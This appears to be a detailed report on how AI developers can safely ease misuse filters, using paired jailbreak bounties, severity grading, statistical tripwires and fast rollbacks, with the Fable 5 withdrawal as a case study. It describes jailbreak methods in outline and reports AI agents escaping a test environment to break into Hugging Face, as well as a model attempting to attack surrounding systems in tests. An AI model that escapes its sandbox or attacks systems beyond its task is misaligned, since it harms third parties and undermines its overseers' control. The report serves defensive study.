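If testers spend 1,000 hours on the strict filter and find no universal jailbreak, the rate at which they would find them could still be up to about three per 1,000 hours, by the rule of three. The same limit applies if they then spend 1,000 hours on the looser filter and find none. The looser filter could therefore be far weaker even though both tests had the same result.

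For example, suppose the true rate rises from 0.1 to 2 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. The first test would then find nothing 90% of the time, and the second 14% of the time. The company would have a 12% chance of two clean rounds, even though the filter had become 20 times easier to beat. If the first rate were 0.01, the filter would have become 200 times easier to beat, and the chance of two clean rounds would be about 13%. Two clean rounds can therefore put an upper bound on each rate but not on the ratio between them.

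To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of breaks, the company needs about 25 breaks of the strict filter and 50 of the looser one. At one break per 1,000 hours on the strict filter, that means 25,000 hours of testing on each filter. At $100 an hour, the two tests would cost $5 million.

Testing with easier tasks takes fewer hours, which is the main practical argument for evasion curves. If testers can get a single harmful request past the strict filter every 10 hours, 250 hours on each filter are enough. But the company then has to assume that a filter twice as easy to beat on single requests is also about twice as easy to beat on a whole project. That assumption could be wrong, so the tests should include at least some long tasks.

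The calculation also treats every hour as equally useful. Ten people who spend 100 hours each will repeat many of their own ideas, while 500 people who spend two hours each may never get past the obvious ones. The two rounds therefore need similar numbers of testers as well as similar total hours.

### Grading the jailbreaks

A count of jailbreaks can stay the same while the danger rises. Testers might find three before the change and three after it, but one of the later ones might work on 20 kinds of attack. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with four axes:

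| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation: work needed to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
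| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Graders add up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the last. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 and grading stops. Otherwise, graders can raise the level given by the total, for instance if the company has no quick fix or an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one, but they can't lower it.

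The technique Amazon's researchers found in June would probably score near zero on capability gain. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all produced the same demonstration.

Scores from different months are hard to compare because the scale measures gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been serious, but would score zero today because every scanner can find the flaw. If widely available models improve between two bounties, jailbreaks of the eased filter may look less severe for that reason alone. The company should regrade the first round against the tools available in the second. It should also leave discoverability out of the comparison, since a confidential report scores low on that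 axis regardless of the filter.

Graders also need to reproduce the results they are shown. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safeguards. According to Kovacs, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. When a filter uses a weaker fallback model, people can easily mistake that model's answers for the stronger one's. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and independent graders would be more convincing.

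### How real attackers differ from paid ones

Bounties may pay too little to attract skilled people. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find, a $25,000 reward works out at $25 an hour, with a high risk of earning nothing. A ransomware gang could expect to make much more. Anthropic's private bounty proved so difficult that the company began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested.

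Hourly pay largely solves the problem for novices, whose total budget is below $30,000 by Clymer and colleagues' definition, but not for criminal groups or states, which can employ specialists for months. A paired test is less sensitive to low pay than a single one, because testers hold back on both filters. But the comparison can still mislead, because an expert who could already beat the strict filter gains little from a looser one, while a moderately skilled attacker may gain a great deal.

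A bounty's rules can also exclude attack methods that work. In the June bounties, participants couldn't use programs to send requests, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Four months earlier, UK AISI had published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs, which had more freedom than the bounty participants, spent about five days trying this technique on Fable 5's safeguards. It got answers to some individual requests but found no universal jailbreak.

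Participants could consult other models, but the tested model had to do all the key intellectual work. The rule is a sensible way to isolate the tested model's contribution, but it leaves out attackers who split a task between two models, as Trajectory Labs did for its four exploits in September. Anthropic's internal attacker, which could rewind and split tasks up, still completed 5% of its short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. The 5% rate shows that an automated attacker can provide the repeated successes a paired comparison needs, though it doesn't mean the filter was weak, because many of the tasks were simple.

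Some people will also withhold the jailbreaks they find. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that a separate bounty programme already held 11 jailbreaks when a single one for Fable 5 became news. 0DIN sells its work in this field, so it has an interest in making the number sound impressive, but a developer still can't assume that its own programme receives every jailbreak. A tester might also hold back a jailbreak in the first round to claim a larger reward in the second, which would make the eased filter look weaker than it is. Offering equal rewards in both rounds and using new testers in the second reduces that temptation.

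The company can estimate how many jailbreaks it is missing by comparing its own bounty's findings with those of an outside programme. If its bounty found 20 jailbreaks, the outside programme found 11 and four appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is 20 × 11 / 4, or 55. The real total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that the company should also buy jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. The prices would be useful even if the company bought very few jailbreaks. If a jailbreak for the strict filter costs $20,000 and one for the looser filter soon sells for $2,000, the looser filter is probably much easier to beat, although a fall in demand could also lower the price.

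## Setting the alarm thresholds in advance

With a tripwire, the company decides how it will respond to the numbers from canaries, shadow scoring and bounties before anyone has a reason to explain them away. If confirmed misuse in the canary rises from 10 cases a week to 17, for example, somebody will point out that 17 could be chance, that the reviewers are new, or that a large customer is waiting for the wider release.

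### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire has five parts, and the company writes all of them down before it eases the filter. With a dashboard, people decide what to do only after they see the measurements.

| Part | Example, for a filter that now allows searches for software flaws |
|---|---|
| Measure | Canary accounts that reviewers confirm as using a search to prepare an attack |
| Threshold | 16 accounts |
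| Time window | One week, with reviews finished three days later |
| Response | Restore the old filter for the whole canary |
| Who must act | The safety engineer on call; if she hasn't acted within an hour, the system does it |

An alarm threshold needs a time window, because 16 accounts could otherwise mean a week's total or a year's. It also needs a named person to respond, since five people may see the alarm and each assume that someone else is handling it.

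The clearest published rule of this kind covers AI models in research, not customers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Unless the teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The post doesn't specify who decides if the three teams disagree.

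Monitoring systems can also act automatically. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which cuts off a research job when a monitor signals it to, and denies all requests if Control Room itself fails. A tripwire needs a similar default. If the weekly count doesn't arrive because a classifier has stopped working, the company should treat the missing count as an alarm. This rule might have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap much sooner.

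A company can test a tripwire on old incidents before relying on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring. In the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI built the monitoring after the incident, so this was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. In September, the monitoring flagged a real breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

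### Early and late measures

Confirmed misuse is the most convincing measure, but it comes late, because a reviewer can confirm an attack only after someone attempts it. Other measures can change while attackers are still preparing.

| Measure | When it moves | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, such as many small variations of a blocked request | Before the first success | Researchers and journalists trying out the filter |
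| New accounts that share a payment method or device | Before or during an attack | A university course signing up |
| Bounty finds | Once paid testers start | Higher rewards or better testers |
| Offers of jailbreaks or approved accounts on criminal markets | Once somebody has something to sell | Fraudsters selling jailbreaks that don't work |
| Misuse that reviewers confirm | After the attempt, plus review time | More reviewers, or stricter ones |
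| Reports from victims | Weeks or months after the attack | Press coverage of crimes involving AI |

The early measures can rise for many innocent reasons, so they should trigger milder responses. If probing jumps, the company might pause the expansion of the canary and double the number of reviews, while a rise in confirmed misuse would lead it to restore the old filter. Victim reports are too slow and too vague to be the main alarm. A hospital hit by ransomware rarely knows whether the attackers used an AI model, or which one.

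A company can also produce an early measure by attacking its own filter automatically. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of Anthropic's bounty participants. Anthropic marked that goal as completed in October, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. A company with such a tool could attack the eased filter every week and set a tripwire on the success rate. Like a bounty, this would measure only how hard the filter is to beat.

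### Checking every week

In the earlier canary example, with a normal rate of 10 cases a week, an alarm set at 16 goes off by chance in about 5% of weeks. That is tolerable for a single check, but over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. After several false alarms, staff will start looking for reasons to ignore the next one. Raising the threshold to 22 cuts the yearly chance to about 4%, but the alarm then catches a doubling of misuse in only 36% of weeks.

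A fixed weekly test also ignores everything from earlier weeks. Counts of 18, 17 and 20 in a row would never reach 22, though together they are strong evidence of a rise. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds this evidence up. If *a* is the normal rate, *b* the rate that should cause alarm and *x* this week's count, the company calculates

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *c*), with *c* = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

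and raises the alarm when *S* reaches a threshold. (Textbooks usually write *k* for *c*.)

The formula for *c* follows from the Poisson distribution. The probability of counting *x* cases is proportional to *b*ˣe⁻ᵇ at the alarming rate and to *a*ˣe⁻ᵃ at the normal rate. The logarithm of the ratio is *x* ln(*b*/*a*) − (*b* − *a*), which is positive when the count is more likely at the alarming rate. Dividing by ln(*b*/*a*) gives *x* − *c*, so *c* is the weekly count that is equally likely at both rates. *S* can't fall below zero, because a negative total from a long quiet period would hide a later rise.

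For *a* = 10 and *b* = 20, *c* is 10/0.693, or about 14.4. While the rate is normal, *x* − *c* averages −4.4, and *S* stays near zero. After the rate doubles, *S* rises by about 5.6 a week and reaches a threshold of 10 in about two weeks. In this example, misuse doubles at the start of week 3.

| Week | Cases | *x* − *c* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −5.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
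| 4 | 17 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 5.6 | 11.8 (alarm) |

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The next table compares two cumulative tests with the two weekly alarms. The delays are averages for when *S* starts at 0.

| Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Weeks to catch a doubling | Weeks to catch a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cases in a week | 5 months | 1.2 | 2.3 |
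| 22 cases in a week | 27 years | 2.8 | 19 |
| Cumulative, threshold 5 | 4 years | 1.6 | About 5 |
| Cumulative, threshold 10 | About 110 years | 2.5 | About 10 |

The cumulative test with a threshold of 10 does better than the weekly alarm at 22 in every column. A threshold of 5 is probably the better choice for most companies, since it catches a doubling almost a week sooner and a false alarm every four years does little harm. But a company running ten such tests would get a false alarm about every five months.

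These figures depend on knowing the normal rate. If the true rate is 12 cases a week instead of 10, the test with a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every six months. The canary's control group helps the company keep *a* up to date. When the canary grows from 1% of traffic to 10%, *a* and *b* grow tenfold, and the company has to recalculate *c* and the threshold. The delays also depend on reviewers confirming each case in the week it happens. If they need another two weeks, the alarm comes two weeks later.

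Public health agencies already use sequential tests to monitor rare vaccine side effects. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health organisations and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, checks its records weekly and sets its alarm thresholds to keep the chance of a false alarm low over the whole monitoring period. In the late 2000s it detected an increase in fever-related seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Later analysis put the increase at about one seizure for every 2,300 doses, so the method can detect a small change in a rare event. But unlike parents, who have every reason to report a seizure, attackers try to keep their cases out of the count.

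### When one case has to be enough

With a threshold of 10, a doubling would produce about 50 cases of misuse before the alarm, 25 more than normal. A company could accept that for attempts at petty fraud but not for biological weapons, where counting would also be too slow. At one case in five weeks, an alarm that needed three cases would take 15 weeks on average, and the company would have had to let all three happen.

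OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm is immediate or cannot be remedied. An alarm based on completed harms of this kind would go off only after a disaster had happened.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more optimistic. It predicts that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse happens, at least where the company can withdraw the model. This is plausible for cybercrime, where attackers tend to repeat whatever works, but less convincing for biology, where someone planning one attack doesn't need to carry out a smaller one first.

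For catastrophic misuse, the threshold should be one credible case, and the company has to define "credible" in advance. It could mean that two specialists working separately can't find an innocent explanation within 24 hours. The company should restrict the account immediately, and restore the old filter if the doubt remains. A confirmed universal jailbreak for biological weapons should count as a case too, even if a paid tester found it.

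This rule will produce false alarms, but they are cheap in comparison. In the earlier biology example, the old filter blocked 17,000 more harmless requests a week than the new one. If each mistaken block costs the user $10, restoring the old filter for a week costs $170,000. For a harm of $100 billion, that is worth paying if restoring the filter lowers the chance of the harm by more than about one in 600,000. The $10 figure is invented, but even at $1,000 a block, the break-even point would be about one in 6,000.

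### What the companies have published

The companies' published thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, not how much people misuse it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds and nine give conditions for halting a release.

| Policy | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | High, biology: gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Strong misuse safeguards before release |
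| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical, cybersecurity: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them | Stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Measures to reduce the risk |

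Each of these specifies when a company should add safeguards as its models improve. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None of the thresholds in the table specifies how much misuse would make a company restore a filter it had eased.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to dealing with that problem. It promises an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard and a way to measure how well the safeguard works, but it gives no figures. Its suggested measures include the time needed to patch a known jailbreak and the number of accounts that testers can open without detection. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for this and doesn't commit the company to restoring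 an earlier setting.

The framework does allow OpenAI to loosen safeguards, but only in response to competitors. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must also judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The condition for loosening safeguards doesn't cover misuse of OpenAI's own models, so it could be met while that misuse was rising.

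Easing a filter might also require a new safety review. The framework covers any significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model that makes the existing safeguards report out of date. Its examples are fine-tuning, releasing a model's weights and adding major new features, so somebody would have to decide whether raising a blocking threshold counts. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's launch safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and that it would keep adjusting them. It announced no condition for starting or reversing this easing.

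Anthropic's published conditions for looser safeguards concern the user or the model. In 2024, Anthropic planned to adjust safeguards for partners after checking how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was, according to its public history of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier version of the policy allowed a weaker standard for models whose capabilities were far enough below its capability thresholds. The public history runs to version 3.3, of May 2026, and gives no rate of misuse at which Anthropic would tighten its filters again.

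### OpenAI's condition for resuming work

A company also has to decide in advance when an alarm is over. Critics argue that OpenAI's rule for a Critical finding in cybersecurity is circular. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI writes that standard itself, and the framework sets no requirements for its contents. The company could meet the condition by writing down whatever safeguards it already has.

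OpenAI acknowledged the gap in April 2025, when none of its models had reached that level, and said it expected to update the framework before one did. Astra reached it before the update. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out a Critical rating, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The company was rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In a 1 September announcement, it confirmed the rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

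That announcement gives some of the evidence behind the decision but doesn't address the charge of circularity. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. The Critical rating also had real consequences, since the delays were costly to OpenAI. But OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% was a pass or whether 85% would have been one too.

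OpenAI has since added more reviews. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning without structured safety documents, and said the company was still working on a framework for them. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public. Outsiders will still find these reviews hard to check unless OpenAI publishes what a model has to achieve.

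A company needs a similar condition for easing the filter again after a rollback. It could require that the repaired classifier catch all of 300 new examples of the attack that set off the alarm, and that participants in a new paired bounty find it no easier to beat than the old filter. Several weeks with little sign of abuse under the restored filter shouldn't count, just as a log with little sign of abuse didn't count before the easing.

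### Who can act, and who can move the threshold

In OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. The chief executive, or a person he designates, can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision. This process may work for a launch that takes weeks to prepare, but it is too slow for an alarm on a Saturday night, even with the framework's fast track for urgent risks.

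When an alarm threshold is crossed, one engineer on call should be able to restore the old filter, but easing it again should require a committee's approval. If restoring the filter also required a committee, the looser filter would stay in place for as long as the members disagreed.

It also helps to name a role, instead of a team, as the owner of each tripwire. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Whoever is right, a tripwire that depends on a particular team can lose its owner in a reorganisation.

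Thresholds can also drift. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Each change may have been sensible, and Anthropic announced them all. But the staff who propose a looser threshold usually know which release it would help, and a series of sensible changes can add up to a much weaker rule.

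The normal rate can drift without anyone deciding to change it. If misuse grows by 5% a month, it doubles in a little over 14 months. A company that recalculates *a* every month from its latest figures will treat each increase as normal and may never get an alarm. It should keep the starting rate as a fixed reference and correct it only for changes that also appear in the control group. It should also freeze the other parts of a tripwire until the current stage of the rollout ends. It can still tighten a tripwire immediately, since that carries little risk of hiding a rise in misuse.

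### Publishing the thresholds

If a company publishes its thresholds, outsiders can check whether it followed them, but attackers can use them too. An attacker who knew about the test with a threshold of 5 could add only two cases a week to the normal 10 and go unnoticed for about six months on average. A vandal or a rival could instead force a rollback by staging ten extra cases in one week. Slow attacks require one group to control much of the misuse, because attackers who act separately can't coordinate their numbers.

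A reasonable compromise is to publish the measures, the responses and the people responsible, but keep the exact thresholds private until the trial ends. To prove later that it didn't change them, the company can publish a cryptographic hash at the start, which is a short code calculated from the document containing the thresholds. Changing a single word of the document would produce a different code. There is little reason to hide the threshold for catastrophic misuse, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that it is one case.

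Outside evaluators could see the numbers earlier. In October 2026, Reuters reported that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Evaluators with this much access could confirm that the company set an alarm threshold before easing its filters and acted when the threshold was crossed. But METR can't see customer data, so its staff couldn't read the conversations and recount the cases. If the company's reviewers had wrongly classified half of the attacks as harmless, METR might not find out.

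The companies also choose their own evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to independence. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to approve the reviewers of its risk reports. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their first assessments deal mainly with how models behave during training and how well OpenAI monitors them, which is a separate problem from misuse by customers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of firms but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief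 executive, had promised. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The same right would be useful for misuse alarms, because an evaluator could report that an alarm had gone off and the company had left the filter as it was, even if the details had to stay secret.

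## Restoring the old filter quickly

After an alarm, abuse can continue until the old filter is blocking requests again. Restoring it may only require changing a single number in a configuration file, but someone has to approve the change, and it has to reach every place where customers use the model.

### From alarm to restored protection

The table gives invented times for the steps of a Saturday-night rollback at two companies, only one of which has prepared for it.

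| Step | What has to happen | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Somebody checks that the alarm isn't a counting error | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Decide | Somebody with authority orders the rollback | No time, because the tripwire specifies it | 12 hours |
| Switch | An engineer restores the old setting | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Spread | The setting reaches every app, region and cloud partner | 1 hour | 24 hours |
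| Open sessions | The old filter takes over running conversations and agents | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Verify | Engineers check that the old filter blocks everywhere | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Total | | About 3.5 hours | About 52 hours |

The switch takes five minutes at both companies, so almost all the difference comes from people and partners.

The prepared company could save another hour by restoring the filter first and checking the alarm afterwards. In the earlier biology example, a week under the old filter cost users $170,000 in mistaken blocks, so an hour costs about $1,000. That is worth paying when one answer could help somebody build a weapon. For routine debugging, where false alarms are more common than serious harm, checking first may be better.

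One slow partner can undo much of the benefit of a fast switch. Suppose 90% of traffic returns to the old filter in five minutes, but the remaining 10% goes through a cloud partner that takes 24 hours. If abuse is spread evenly across traffic, about as much gets through as if all traffic had stayed on the eased filter for 2.5 hours (0.9 × 5 minutes + 0.1 × 24 hours). If attackers notice and move to the slow partner, the equivalent rises to as much as 24 hours. Some partners also hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it themselves. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advise developers to require such partners to carry out any restriction the developer orders.

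How quickly the old filter reaches open sessions depends on when the system looks up the filter setting. If it does so for every request, the old filter applies from the next message. If it does so only at the start of a session, an agent on a long task could keep the looser filter for hours. But stopping an agent abruptly can do damage, for example when it is halfway through moving a customer's database. Handing the task to a weaker model is less disruptive, and Fable 5's filter already works this way. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a customer whose request is blocked mid-conversation pays Fable prices up to that point and Opus prices afterwards. Neither stopping the agent nor switching models stops programs the agent has already written, because those run without the model.

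The company can use its shadow scores to verify the rollback. In the earlier example, the old filter would have blocked 20,000 conversations a week that the looser one let through, or about 120 an hour. If blocks rise by only 60 an hour after the rollback, about half the traffic is probably still on the looser filter. Engineers should also test every product and partner with requests that the old filter always blocks, since a small partner that missed the change would barely affect the total.

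### Keeping the old filter ready

A stored copy of the old classifier may not work when the company needs it, either because the main model has changed or because engineers have given the classifier's servers to another project.

Live shadow scoring prevents most of these problems, because the old classifier is already processing current traffic and the company only has to let it block again. A company that scores stored logs overnight can be less sure the classifier will work, since it may be too slow for live conversations. Whenever the company updates the main model, it should run the old classifier on a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests, paired with the new model's answers. If the classifier fails, the company should repair it before releasing the update.

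Drills test people as well as software. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff for likely and serious events, including unforeseen kinds, and agreeing on who makes decisions when senior managers are unavailable. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model starts to misbehave at 1 am and an automatic limit cuts off most customers. By 5 am the security team suspects a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down on her own authority. A drill would show whether a real team leader knows she has that authority and whether her login works.

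A company can run a drill on its canary by restoring the old filter for an hour without warning the on-call engineer, and timing each step. Some drills should include the cloud partners, where the longest delays are likely. Ten successful drills would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, so drills are better at finding faults than at proving that a rollback will work.

### Choosing a response

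O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what to do once a released model proves dangerous. Their list of responses, probably the first systematic one, has five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its abilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes up this list and adds that the measures depend on thresholds, logging and continuous monitoring.

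Another scenario in the 2023 paper closely resembles easing a filter. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. People can now run agents without interruption, and some use them for a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company finds out from journalists. It restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work affects safety, such as emergency services, and lifts it again only after several months of work on the attackers.

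For a misuse filter, the main responses are as follows. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Response | Speed | What it stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or restrict an account | Minutes | One known attacker | The attacker can open another account |
| Roll back one group or topic | Minutes to hours | New abuse in that group or topic | Attackers may move elsewhere |
| Roll back everything | Minutes to hours | Whatever the old filter catches | All the old mistaken blocks return |
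| Fall back to a weaker model | Minutes to hours | Help that only the stronger model can give | Honest users get worse answers |
| Train a new classifier | Days to weeks | Techniques that the old filter also missed | Often more false positives at first |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | All further use of that model | Every user loses it |

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the immediate damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause. A company will often need both. It might ban the attacker and restore the old filter within an hour, then spend two weeks training a classifier that can tell the attack from legitimate work.

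A partial rollback is usually enough when the company understands the abuse. If all the confirmed cases involve searches for software flaws, restoring the biology filter would frustrate doctors without stopping any of the abuse. If the cause is unclear, a full rollback is safer. Exempting vetted users can also fail, because attackers could break into their accounts. In a third scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company considers such an exemption but rejects it for this reason.

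Banning an attacker immediately also has a drawback, because it reveals that the company has noticed them. Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to learn the intruder's identity and methods. Waiting may be reasonable when the attacker is attempting fraud, but it would be reckless if they were seeking help with biological weapons.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after releasing it because of a US government order, not a company tripwire. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had told Anthropic about a way around the filter. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else, and then with the Treasury secretary. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least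 five other companies also contacted officials.

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and, to selected partners, Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells the government about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export control order arrives |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page reports the suspension |
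| 12 June, 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service posts its own notice |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

Axios reports the time of the call, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order. The times of the notices come from copies in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), converted on the assumption that the site uses UTC.

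The two sides describe that Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without warning.

The order required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everybody. A company that could quickly check nationality might have kept the models available to some users.

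Access ended a little over four and a half hours after the order. Anthropic was also talking to officials during the day, so the technical work may have taken much less time. News of the shutdown took longer to pass through companies that resell access. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify, which forwards customers' requests to AI models, reported failing requests at 4:25 the next morning, Washington time. A reseller that missed a filter rollback might not notice, because the model would keep answering requests, whereas requests to a withdrawn model fail.

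Access also returned unevenly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Amazon's Bedrock service on 1 July. A newer way of reaching it through Bedrock returned a "not found" error that day but worked by 5 July, according to Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called* (2026).

### Whether the bypass justified the order

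Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) describes a concern that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could misuse powerful models. An official told Axios that other companies' models were less capable than Mythos and so posed no comparable threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the bypass or pausing access, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness".

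Anthropic replied that the bypass was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, also thought the response was out of proportion.

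The public evidence favours Anthropic on the examples in the report, but most of it comes from Anthropic. The company's first statement mentioned only finding flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, though every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic compared the models only on Amazon's examples, so the results can't show what the technique might have obtained from Fable 5 on harder code. The government published no comparable evidence for its view. In August, senators criticised the order's process and transparency in a letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026).

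Rolling back the filter wouldn't have stopped the bypass, because it worked on the filter Fable 5 launched with, and the model had never had a stricter one. Anthropic therefore trained the new classifier mentioned earlier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produces more false positives. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The company later eased the cyber filter again with Fable 5.1.

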